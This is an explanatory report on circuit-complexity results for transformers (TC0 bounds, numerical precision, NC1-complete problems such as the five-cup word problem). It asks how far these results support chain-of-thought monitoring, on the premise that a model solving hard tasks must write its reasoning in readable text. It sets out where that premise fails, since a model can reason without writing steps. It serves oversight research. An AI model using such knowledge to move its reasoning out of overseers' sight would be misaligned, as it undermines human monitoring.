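# What transformer expressivity theorems do and do not imply about the need for reasoning tokens

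## Layers, written steps and circuit classes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Expressivity theorems describe what a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whether or not training finds that setting. Many of them come from circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the logic circuits that solve them. The best-known theorem limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass through its layers. Others show that this limit is higher when the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers.

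Those intermediate tokens have names such as chain of thought, scratchpad and reasoning tokens. They matter to AI safety because people can read them. If a model cannot solve a hard problem without writing down its working, someone who reads that working has a chance to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its case for this kind of oversight on the transformer's architecture. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) gives the popular version of the argument, in which a model can get only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and feeds it back in. How much of this follows from the theorems depends on details of the architecture and of the complexity classes.

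### How a decoder transformer computes

A transformer that generates text is called a decoder, and one run of the input through all its layers is a forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation roughly as follows. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers that encodes both the token and its place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through L layers, each of which applies attention and then a small feed-forward network. Attention brings information to each position from elsewhere in the text. For position i, the model scores each position j up to and including i by how well a "query" vector computed at i matches a "key" vector computed at j. It converts the scores into weights α(i,j) that add up to one, and takes the weighted average Σ α(i,j)·v(j) of the "value" vectors at those positions. Later positions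 get weight zero, a rule called masking. The feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token.

A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, but it must finish each layer before starting the next. A ten-token prompt and a ten-thousand-token prompt pass through the same number of layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper.

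To write more than one token, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again on the longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, express this as a recursion. Let f be the function that takes a text to its next token. Then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins two pieces of text end to end. A one-token answer given at once is f(x), which costs one forward pass. The same answer after k reasoning tokens is f(fᵏ(x)), which costs k + 1 passes, each of which has to wait for the one before.

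Writing a token helps because later positions have only limited access to a transformer's earlier intermediate results. The model stores most of these results in the KV cache, and later positions read them through attention. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call the stored results "depth-frozen" because only layers above layer ℓ can read what layer ℓ produced. Suppose a 40-layer model is tracking a ball under a set of cups, and at some position it works out in layer 30 that the ball is under cup 2. The next position can use that fact only from layer 31 onward, so it has ten layers left in which to build on it. If the fact emerges only in layer 40, no later position can read it from the cache, because there is no higher layer. A chain of dependent results climbs at least one layer each time it moves to a later position, so it reaches the top layer after at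 most 40 such moves, however long the text is.

Writing "2" gets around this. The token enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 40 layers can work on it. T written tokens thus allow a chain of up to about T × L dependent layer computations, where a single pass allows L. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning that it does the job of a loop in an ordinary program. The token can hold much less information than the vector it replaces. As Wang and colleagues point out, a token drawn from a vocabulary V carries at most log₂|V| bits, or just under 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000, while the vector holds D numbers, typically thousands.

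Not every leading model runs a fixed number of layers once, in order. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", which means that some layers run repeatedly before the model outputs a token. If the number of repeats does not grow with the input, this amounts to a larger fixed number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

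### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram without loops. Input bits pass through gates, each of which computes a simple logical function, and a final gate gives the output. A circuit's *size* is how many gates it has, and its *depth* is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the final gate. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) interprets depth as time. With one processor for every gate, a circuit of depth d finishes in time proportional to d. The minimum depth needed to compute a function therefore measures how much of the work must happen in sequence, no matter how much hardware is available.

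A circuit's depth means little without a limit on its size. Any function can be computed by a very shallow circuit that acts as a lookup table with an entry for every possible input, but the table doubles in size with each additional input bit. Complexity theorists therefore usually require *polynomial* size, meaning that for inputs of n bits, the number of gates must stay below some fixed power of n. The depth required also depends on fan-in, the number of inputs a single gate may take. One AND gate with unlimited fan-in can check whether 1,024 bits are all 1, while two-input gates need a tree ten levels deep.

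A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a *circuit family*, a sequence with one circuit for each input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider only uniform families, in which some simple procedure produces the circuit for length n when given n. This restriction prevents answers from being built into the wiring. Transformers fit this picture fairly well, because unrolling the layers over n tokens in effect gives a circuit for length n, and the same weights are used at every length.

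Five classes of problem come up again and again in this literature.

| Class | What a solution may use | An everyday problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Sorting a list of numbers |
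| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n, with gates of at most two inputs | Finding the order of five cups after a long list of shuffles |
| L | A step-by-step program with working memory proportional to log n | Following a treasure hunt in which each card names the next card |
| P | A step-by-step program that takes a number of steps polynomial in n | Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a stock of "if this and that, then the other" rules |

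An AC0 circuit can compute every carry in an addition at once, although at school we work them out from right to left. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right generates one and every column in between passes it along, and this condition is an OR of ANDs. However, AC0 circuits cannot count. They cannot determine whether more than half of n bits are 1, or whether the number of 1s is odd, a problem known as parity.

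MAJORITY gates let a circuit count, so it can sort a list at a depth that doesn't grow with the list's length. The circuit compares every pair of numbers simultaneously, then counts for each number how many others are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list.

With the cups, the natural procedure is to follow the shuffles one by one, but there is a quicker one. Two consecutive shuffles combine into a single shuffle. Combine neighbors in pairs, all at once, and a list of 1,024 becomes a list of 512, then 256, and after ten rounds a single shuffle remains. The number of rounds still grows with the list, though slowly, and nobody has found a way to hold it constant with polynomially many gates. (In the technical literature this is the word problem for S5, S5 being the set of all rearrangements of five objects.)

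The treasure hunt needs only enough memory for the number of the current card and a count of steps, which detects trails that run in circles. For a million cards, each takes 20 bits. The rules problem in the last row, Horn-clause satisfiability, also has a simple procedure. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each round may depend on the one before, and there can be about as many rounds as there are rules. Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems *complete* for P, meaning that every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation, so it is as hard as any problem in the class.

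The classes nest:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

A TC0 circuit is an AC0 circuit that may also use MAJORITY gates. A logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can compute MAJORITY, so NC1 contains TC0. A program can evaluate a logarithmic-depth circuit one path at a time, remembering only its position on the current path, which takes logarithmic memory. A program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many distinct states, and it loops forever if it repeats one, so it must finish in polynomial time if it finishes at all.

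Only the leftmost inclusion is known to be strict, because MAJORITY provably lies outside AC0. No one has proved whether the others are strict or are equalities, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is open. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, call it a widely held conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. AI systems have recently made progress on a related problem. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the classes VP and VNP differ, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a central algebraic analogue of separating P from NP. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't settle any of the inclusions above.

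### What "asymptotic" and "worst-case" mean

Every class in the table is defined *asymptotically*, by what happens as the input length n grows without limit. "Constant depth", often written O(1), means that the same bound on depth holds for all n, and O(log n) means that the depth may grow in proportion to log n. The definitions are also *worst-case*, because a circuit family solves a problem only if it gives the right output on every input of every length.

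No AC0 circuit family computes parity, but a shallow circuit can compute it for every ten-bit string. Of the 1,024 possible inputs, 512 have an odd number of 1s. The circuit has one AND gate for each of those 512 strings, which fires only on that string (NOT gates handle the zeros), and a single OR gate that combines their outputs. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as the input length keeps growing. At 100 bits, the same design would need about 6 × 10²⁹ AND gates. If one of the 512 AND gates is removed, the ten-bit circuit is wrong on one string and right on the other 1,023, an accuracy of 99.9%. It then no longer computes ten-bit parity in the worst-case sense, which requires a correct answer on every input.

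The theory idealizes transformers in the same way. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat input length as unbounded, as with any abstract machine, and note that a real model has a large but fixed context window, such as 256,000 tokens.

He and colleagues grade tasks by how badly shallow circuits must fail on them, where "shallow" means TC0 under the usual assumption about numerical precision. A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit family gets every input right. It is *average-case serial* if every such family misses at least some fixed fraction of inputs once the inputs are long enough, and *maximally serial* if no such family beats guessing by more than a negligible margin on long inputs. If a task is only inherently serial, a shallow circuit can still succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs, so a model could score close to 100% without writing any steps.

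### Three senses of "need"

The claim that a task needs reasoning tokens can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Saying that a task needs reasoning tokens can mean that no weights of a given architecture would solve it without them, which this report calls *architectural need*. Merrill and Sabharwal mean this when they write that standard transformers cannot perfectly solve certain problems at scale "even with ideal parameters". Only a mathematical argument can establish architectural need, since nobody can try every setting of the weights.

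Saying that a model needs written steps can also mean that a particular trained model fails without them, which is *model-specific need*. Different weights might succeed without them, but training did not find those weights. Researchers can test for this need by preventing the model from writing anything before its answer and measuring how well it does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports work of this kind under the name "no-CoT capability". Reasoning without written steps was better in models with lower perplexity (those that predict text better), and some architectural changes also improved it. This need can therefore decrease from one model to the next.

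The weakest meaning is *mere benefit*, where the model can do the task without writing out the steps but does it better or more reliably with them.

Multiplying two long numbers illustrates the difference. Multiplication is in TC0, so the circuit bound gives no reason to think that a transformer has an architectural need for written steps here. A given model might still get nearly every product wrong unless it writes out the partial sums, which would be a model-specific need. A better model might get 90% of products right without written steps and 99% with them, in which case the steps are a benefit.

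A model may also spell out its reasoning on tasks it could have done silently, where the writing isn't needed in any of these senses. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so. They define necessity as models being "unable to complete the task without CoT". Read literally, this is model-specific need, although their argument for necessity starts from the architecture.

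### The inference from the theorems to readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues call their position the "externalized reasoning property". It holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes there. They base the second claim on pretraining, in which models learn from human text and so tend to use words much as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the first claim in terms of circuits. A transformer does a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence unless it writes tokens, so tasks that require a long sequence of dependent steps should force it to write.

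1. *One forward pass computes only functions in TC0.* This is a theorem about every transformer with a fixed number of layers, given an assumption about the precision of its arithmetic.
2. *The task lies outside TC0.* This is a claim about the task, whatever machine attempts it.
3. *The bound bites at the sizes and accuracies that matter.* The theorem is asymptotic and worst-case, whereas a user has an input of some definite length and wants the answer to be right most of the time.
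4. *The trained model has no other route to the answer.* It has not, for instance, picked up a rule of thumb that works on the inputs it actually meets.
5. *The missing computation must therefore appear as readable text.* The work that one pass cannot do has to go into the reasoning tokens, and in a form that a person who reads them can follow.

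## Why a single forward pass stays within TC0

The inference starts from the claim that one forward pass computes only functions in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved this for transformers with *log precision*, meaning that on an input of n tokens every value inside the model has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c. They turned a transformer with d layers into a circuit of threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1 and which MAJORITY gates can imitate. The circuit has depth

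3 + (9 + 2a)·d,

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. Neither a nor d depends on n. If a were 10, a 40-layer transformer would become a circuit of depth 1,163 for prompts of any length.

### One layer as a circuit

Most of the proof consists of lookup tables. A value with c·log₂ n bits can take only nᶜ different values, so any function of it fits in a table with nᶜ rows. The number of rows doubles with every extra bit of input, but it stays polynomial in n because the input has only about log n bits. The circuit for such a table is three levels deep and has the same design as the one for ten-bit parity.

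For each position i, the circuit for one layer then works as follows:

1. For every position j, a table gives the score of the pair (i, j), with the exponential already applied (depth 3).
2. An adder sums these scores (depth a).
3. For every j, a table divides the score by that sum and multiplies the vector at j by the result (depth 3).
4. An adder sums the weighted vectors (depth a).
5. A table applies the feed-forward network (depth 3).

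Each layer therefore has 9 + 2a levels. The circuits for different positions and attention heads run in parallel, so they add width but not depth. Three more levels at the bottom produce the initial token vectors.

Only the adders need to count, so only they need threshold gates. With these gates, a circuit can add n numbers in a constant number of rounds, whereas adding them one at a time would take n rounds and adding them in pairs would take log n. To add 1,000 binary numbers, the circuit lines them up and counts the 1s in every column at once. Each count is at most 1,000, so it fits in ten bits, and the counts give ten numbers with the same total as the original thousand. A second round of counting reduces the ten to four. In general, two rounds reduce n numbers to about log log n. Lookup tables on short blocks of columns reduce those to two, and the carry trick from the table of classes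 adds the last pair. Numbers inside a transformer are floating-point, with a significand (the digits) and an exponent (the position of the point), so Merrill and Sabharwal shift each one into a long integer, add the integers exactly, and round once at the end.

The circuits must also form a uniform family. Without uniformity, the circuit for length n could ignore its input and output a stored bit that records whether the n-th computer program halts, which no algorithm can determine in general. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore showed that a single program with memory proportional to log n can print the circuit for every n. Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), shows that the embedding, attention, activation and output can each be computed in uniform TC0. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes that this established a stricter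 kind of uniformity, in which a program can compute the properties of individual gates in time proportional to log n.

The theorem covers one prediction. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, it does not cover a decoder that reads its own earlier output. The TC0 bound therefore does not necessarily apply to a transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

### Softmax by ordinary arithmetic

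If the vector at each position holds 4,096 numbers of log₂ n bits each, the lookup table for the feed-forward network has n⁴⁰⁹⁶ rows. That number is polynomial in n, so the theorem still holds, but the table is not a realistic description of what the layer does. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) builds the circuit from arithmetic operations instead.

TC0 circuits can add, compare, multiply and divide two integers, and can add or multiply n of them, even when each integer has polynomially many bits. Multiplying two integers reduces to adding many, since the schoolbook method adds shifted copies of one of them. Division is harder, but one way to do it is to scale the divisor to the form 1 − u, with u between 0 and ½, and use the series 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …. Each power of u is a product of copies of u, and a circuit can compute all the powers in parallel. A 2002 theorem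 by Hesse, Allender and Barrington shows that TC0 circuits can compute these products.

Softmax also needs exponentials, because the attention weight from position i to position j is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all positions k. To compute eˣ, Chiang writes x = k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Then eˣ = 2ᵏ·eʳ. Multiplying by 2ᵏ only moves the binary point, and the series

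eʳ ≈ 1 + r + r²/2! + r³/3! + …

converges fast for such a small r. For x = 5, k is 7 and r is about 0.148, and the first four terms already give 148.41, which agrees with e⁵ to two decimal places. For p bits of accuracy the number of terms grows only in proportion to p. The circuit computes all the terms at once and adds them with a single many-input adder.

### More bits and fewer bits

Chiang's construction still works when the numbers have polynomially many bits, such as n², so the log-precision assumption was stricter than necessary. He also restates the result without mentioning precision. Suppose a transformer computes with exact real numbers and answers yes or no according to the sign of its final output. If that output never comes closer to zero than 2 to the power of minus some polynomial in n, the function is in TC0. A simple program must be able to produce the digits of the weights,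 or the circuits would not be uniform. For the polynomial n² and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the minimum distance from zero is a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point. Chiang concedes that such precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result shows that the TC0 bound is not an artifact of low precision.

Using fewer bits does change the complexity class. In the 16-bit format BF16, a number has eight significant binary digits. If you start from zero and keep adding 1, the total rises normally to 256. But 257 needs nine digits, so the machine rounds it back to 256, and the total stays there however many more 1s you add. In the 8-bit format E4M3, which has four significant digits, the total stops at 16. A model that uses a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition therefore can't count correctly on long enough inputs.

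*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with constant precision, a single pass computes only functions in AC0, which is TC0 without MAJORITY gates. The proof treats the running total as the state of a machine with finitely many states, one for each number the format can represent. Rounded addition preserves order, meaning that if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. Repeating the same block of additions can therefore only move the total in one direction until it stops changing, so the total can never alternate between two values as a parity counter must. AC0 circuits can simulate machines that never cycle in this way, by a theorem of McNaughton and Papert.

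The same paper found a gap in the log-precision results. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, add all n numbers exactly and round once, whereas hardware rounds at each step. (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) can then differ, but the fast adder relies on them being equal. Li and colleagues recovered the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. They left the question open for log-precision floating-point numbers rounded at every step.

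Rounding can also add abilities. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, studied transformers that receive no information about token positions. With exact arithmetic, such a model cannot tell one ordering of its input from another. With rounded arithmetic it can, because the order of the additions affects the sum. The first two tokens remain interchangeable, since x + y equals y + x. The paper also shows that, because a rounded total can get stuck, the model cannot compute some functions that ignore word order on long inputs, however many layers it has. On short inputs it can compute all of them.

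### Attention, width and depth

Theorists often replace softmax with simpler rules. *Unique hard attention* copies the value at the single highest-scoring position. *Average hard attention* averages the values equally across all positions tied for the highest score. The known bounds on a single pass, most of them from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, depend on both the attention rule and the numerical precision.

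| Attention | Constant bits | About log n bits | More bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | AC0 | AC0 | AC0, for any rational numbers |
| Average hard | AC0 | TC0 | TC0, for any rational weights, if the model has no layer normalization |
| Softmax | AC0 | TC0 | TC0 up to polynomially many bits; some real-valued weights escape it |

Unique hard attention stays in the bottom class because it never averages, so extra precision doesn't enable it to count. Deployed models use softmax attention, which can get arbitrarily close to average hard attention if the scores are first divided by a small number, the temperature, to exaggerate the differences between them. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that softmax attention can match average hard attention exactly at log precision, provided the temperature can depend on the input length.

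The AC0 and TC0 bounds in Li and colleagues' theorems hold even when width, the number of values in each position's vector, grows as any polynomial in n. A wider model computes strictly more functions than a narrow one, but they all remain within the same bound. At polynomial width, transformers can compute everything in AC0 with constant precision and everything in TC0 with log precision.

A model of ordinary width probably falls well short of computing everything in TC0. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or n¹⁰. Svete and colleagues close this gap by appending polynomially many blank tokens to the input, which give the model more positions to work in. With this padding, they could determine the exact class for each combination of assumptions, and only precision and depth affected it. Each position needs about log n bits in total for the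 model to tell n positions apart, but the class depends on whether those bits form many short numbers or a few long ones. A model with constant precision and growing width remains in AC0, while growing precision raises it to TC0 at any width.

TC0 is therefore an upper limit, and a given transformer may not be able to solve a particular TC0 problem in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d, but only when the prompt describes the circuit.

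Only depth that grows with n removes the TC0 bound on a single forward pass. If the number of layers d grows with n, the circuit's depth, 3 + (9 + 2a)·d, grows too, and the argument for constant depth no longer holds. A model that repeats a block of layers (log n)ᵏ times, again with Svete and colleagues' blank tokens, reaches TCᵏ, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate. Such a model loses some of the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

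### Which assumption fits a deployed model

A deployed model computes with 8- or 16-bit numbers, however long the prompt is. This looks like constant precision, and Merrill and Sabharwal agree that practical models are more restricted than their own assumption allows. Li and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 2, which reads up to 4,096 tokens in BF16. They point out that this format has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

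Taken literally, though, the constant-precision assumption gives poor predictions. It implies that a single pass cannot compute parity or majority, yet Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers in 16-bit arithmetic to add long lists of numbers modulo 2 or modulo 7, and the models reached high accuracy without writing steps. The researchers attribute this to the sequences being too short for the AC0 bound to matter, and say that at such lengths 16-bit numbers are "like log-precision". Hardware also helps, because chips often keep the running total of a long sum in 32 bits even when the inputs have 16. A count kept this way stops increasing only at 16,777,216, far beyond a context window of 256,000 tokens.

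"Constant" and "logarithmic" precision describe how the number of bits changes as input length grows without limit, so neither label can be literally true of a single deployed model. For example, a model with 16-bit numbers and a window of 65,536 tokens has a precision that is both a constant and exactly log₂ 65,536. Extending the window to about four billion tokens would fit the constant case if the precision stayed at 16 bits and the logarithmic case if it rose to 32, and the original model is consistent with both. Its fixed window also allows only finitely many inputs, so a large enough lookup table can reproduce it, and whatever it computes is technically in AC0.

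TC0 is the safer bound to use in the argument about reasoning tokens because it contains AC0, so it is a valid upper bound in either case. An argument based on the tighter AC0 bound would imply that models need written steps to compute parity at lengths where they plainly don't.

### Limits without rounding

Theoretical models of transformers use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and for a while these models seemed to have no limits on what they could compute. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that average-hard-attention transformers with unrestricted fractions can recognize any language, meaning any set of strings. In the construction, the transformer encodes the entire input as one fraction, and the feed-forward network computes from it whether the input belongs to the language. This requires the feed-forward network to be able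 to compute any function, which no network of fixed size can do.

Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, found limits that hold for real-valued softmax transformers with no assumption about precision. They measure an architecture by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs it can *shatter*. An architecture shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label them yes or no, some setting of the weights produces that labeling. For example, suppose a model has one weight t and answers yes to a number x when x > t. It can shatter any single number but not two, because no t gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so its VC dimension is 1.

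Dooley and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, heads and dimensions grows no faster than n⁴ on inputs of length n. The model's answers change only when its weights cross certain boundary surfaces, so a bound on the number of separate pieces these surfaces can form limits the number of ways the model can label a set of inputs. Attention contributes about n² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the logarithm of the bound grows as the square of the number of exponentials, which gives n⁴.

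Any collection of functions with a larger VC dimension than the architecture's must contain some that the architecture cannot compute. The collection of all yes-or-no functions on n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ, which refutes the claim about arbitrary languages. The same argument applies to *symmetric* functions, which depend only on how many times each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible tallies grows as n⁵, and so does the VC dimension, so on long inputs the architecture cannot compute some symmetric functions with any setting of the weights. If the input includes a real number, no transformer can read a digit whose position grows faster than n⁴, so extra digits are also of limited use as storage.

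Transformers with real-valued weights can still compute functions outside uniform TC0. Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a randomly generated program halts, and no program can compute its digits. With Ω as a weight, a transformer can decide whether the fraction of 1s in a string is below Ω, which no algorithm can do. For any given length, a single threshold gate set to the right count can make this decision, so the problem is in nonuniform TC0. It is outside uniform TC0 because no program can find the right count for every length.

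Dooley and colleagues' proofs leave out rounding, so rounding errors might in principle let a real machine exceed the limits they prove, much as these errors let Park and colleagues' models detect word order. Dooley and colleagues reply that developers routinely train models at high precision and then compress them to fewer bits without catastrophic loss, which would be surprising if the models depended on exact rounding. This is decent evidence about trained models but weak evidence about all possible settings of the weights.

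These limits concern how much a fixed set of weights can store, and they provide little support for the idea that some tasks need sequential work. Any symmetric function on six symbols has a shallow threshold circuit for each input length, which counts the symbols and looks up the tally in a table of about n⁵ rows. The limits also don't exclude a problem like tracking the cups. Dooley and colleagues have a related bound for a single trained transformer that grows as n⁶, but no yes-or-no problem over a finite set of symbols can exceed a constant times n on that measure, so the bound excludes none of these problems. They note that a sufficiently strong bound for such a problem would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because transformers can simulate a class of circuits about which very little has been proved. The usual argument for excluding a particular problem of this kind from a single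 pass still requires limited precision and a conjecture that the problem lies outside TC0.

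## Problems thought to lie outside TC0, and the conjectures behind them

The TC0 bound rules out solving a task in a single forward pass only if the task lies outside TC0. No one has proved this for the problems that transformer papers usually give as examples. Theorems show that each one is complete for some larger class, so a TC0 solution to it would yield TC0 solutions to everything in that class. Researchers conjecture that the larger class differs from TC0, which would put the problem outside TC0.

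| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 exactly if |
|---|---|---|
| Following shuffles of five cups (the S5 word problem) | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Evaluating a logical formula with nested brackets | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding whether corridors connect two rooms | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| The same with one-way corridors | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Evaluating a circuit, given its wiring and its inputs | P | TC0 ≠ P |

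NL, which lies between L and P, contains the problems that a program with logarithmic memory could solve if it could guess and always guessed correctly. Because the classes nest, TC0 ≠ NC1 implies the other three conjectures, and TC0 ≠ P is the weakest of the four. If someone found a TC0 circuit family for the cups problem, formula evaluation would also be in TC0, but circuit evaluation might still lie outside it. This makes circuit evaluation the safest example of a problem outside TC0 and the cups problem the riskiest.

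### Five cups by hand

Cups A, B, C, D and E sit in places 1 to 5, and two shuffles can rearrange them. *Shift* moves each cup one place to the right, except the last, which goes to the front. *Weave* moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, the one in 4 to 2, and the one in 2 to 1. Suppose we apply shift, then weave, then undo shift, then undo weave.

| Move | Row afterwards |
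|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Shift | E A B C D |
| Weave | A C E D B |
| Undo shift | C E D B A |
| Undo weave | D C A E B |

If the order of shuffles made no difference, the two undoings would restore the original row. Instead, every cup ends up somewhere new.

These four moves can act as an AND gate. Suppose bit x controls whether the shift and its undoing take place, and bit y controls whether the weave and its undoing do. If x is 0, only the weave and its undoing remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, the shift and its undoing cancel in the same way, so the row changes only if both bits are 1.

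The gates can also be nested. Repeating the combined move takes a cup from place 1 to 3, 2, 5, 4 and back to 1, so it cycles through all five places, as shift and weave do. After the places are renumbered, the whole block can therefore replace the shift in a larger block. Merging one fixed shuffle into the end of a block negates its result, which gives NOT, and AND and NOT together give OR. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ shuffles. For depth log₂ n, that is at most n² shuffles, or about a million for 1,024 inputs and ten levels.

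David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five cups through a sequence of shuffles is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 circuits, which have constant depth and polynomial size, could track the cups, they could also solve every problem in NC1.

The construction fails if the moves commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, as with turning a dial by various amounts. The sequence "shift, weave, undo, undo" then always cancels out, and the final position depends only on how often each turn occurs, which MAJORITY gates can count.

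With three cups the order does matter, but a circuit can still find the result by counting. Every shuffle of three cups consists of an optional flip, which swaps two of them, and a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places. A flip reverses the direction of every rotation that comes after it. The circuit can count the flips before each rotation, reverse the rotation if the count is odd, and add up all the rotations modulo 3. It counts in parallel, so the depth stays constant however long the list is.

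A commutator combines two shuffles by doing both and then undoing both. The commutators of three-cup shuffles are all rotations, and rotations commute, so a second round of commutators leaves only the identity, the shuffle that moves nothing. Four cups take one more round. With five cups, the commutators generate 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, and the commutators of those 60 generate the same 60 again. More rounds therefore never reduce the group to the identity, which allows gates to nest to any depth. Groups that do reduce to the identity, such as the shuffles of three or four cups, are called *solvable*, and their word problems are in TC0.

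### Formulas, corridors and circuits

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to school mathematics instead of cups. Its first task is to evaluate an expression with brackets and the four operations. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so that every number is a single token. Modulo 7, for instance, (5 + 4) × (6 − 2) is 2 × 4, which is 1.

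The difficulty comes from nested brackets. A TC0 circuit can add or multiply a list of numbers, but an expression with brackets can encode any logical formula, because for the values 0 and 1, x × y is AND and 1 − x is NOT. Feng and colleagues proved that if TC0 differs from NC1, then for any fixed number of layers and any width polynomial in the input length, there is some length at which no log-precision transformer of that size evaluates every expression correctly in one pass. They proved the same for solving systems of linear equations. They attribute the difficulty to how little of the work can run in parallel, not to the total amount of work.

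In a formula, each intermediate result feeds only one later step. Even a deeply nested formula can therefore be rearranged into one of logarithmic depth, so formula evaluation is no harder than NC1. A circuit may use a result many times, and nobody knows a general way to make it shallow without a huge increase in size. A program that runs for polynomially many steps can be written as a circuit with one band of gates per step, so evaluating circuits is as hard as any problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit-evaluating transformer doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it needs more layers for deeper circuits.

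The problems with corridors fall in between. If each room has one exit, finding a route is the treasure hunt from the table of classes, which is complete for L. With two-way corridors and many exits, a walker with little memory could easily go round in circles, and for years the best small-memory method was to wander at random. Omer Reingold showed in 2004 that randomness is unnecessary, which put that problem in L too. With one-way corridors, the problem is complete for NL. In October 2026 OpenAI extended Reingold's result to every problem that a program with logarithmic memory can solve using coin flips, which gives L = RL = BPL. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that a proof in the proof checker Lean followed. The result means that randomness doesn't let programs with logarithmic memory solve more problems, but it doesn't determine whether TC0 equals L or NL.

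### What TC0 contains

Sorting is in TC0, and so is the arithmetic in Chiang's softmax circuit: addition, multiplication, division and the product of a long list of numbers. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) sketches a way to turn such a product into a sum by replacing each factor with its logarithm. Checking that several types of brackets match is also in TC0, but evaluating the expression inside them probably isn't.

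How hard a problem is for people is therefore a poor guide to whether it lies in TC0. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million digit multiplications, and few people would finish without a mistake. Following five cups through 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 easy steps, which a patient child could manage. But a circuit can compute the million digit products simultaneously because they don't depend on one another, while each arrangement of the cups depends on the one before.

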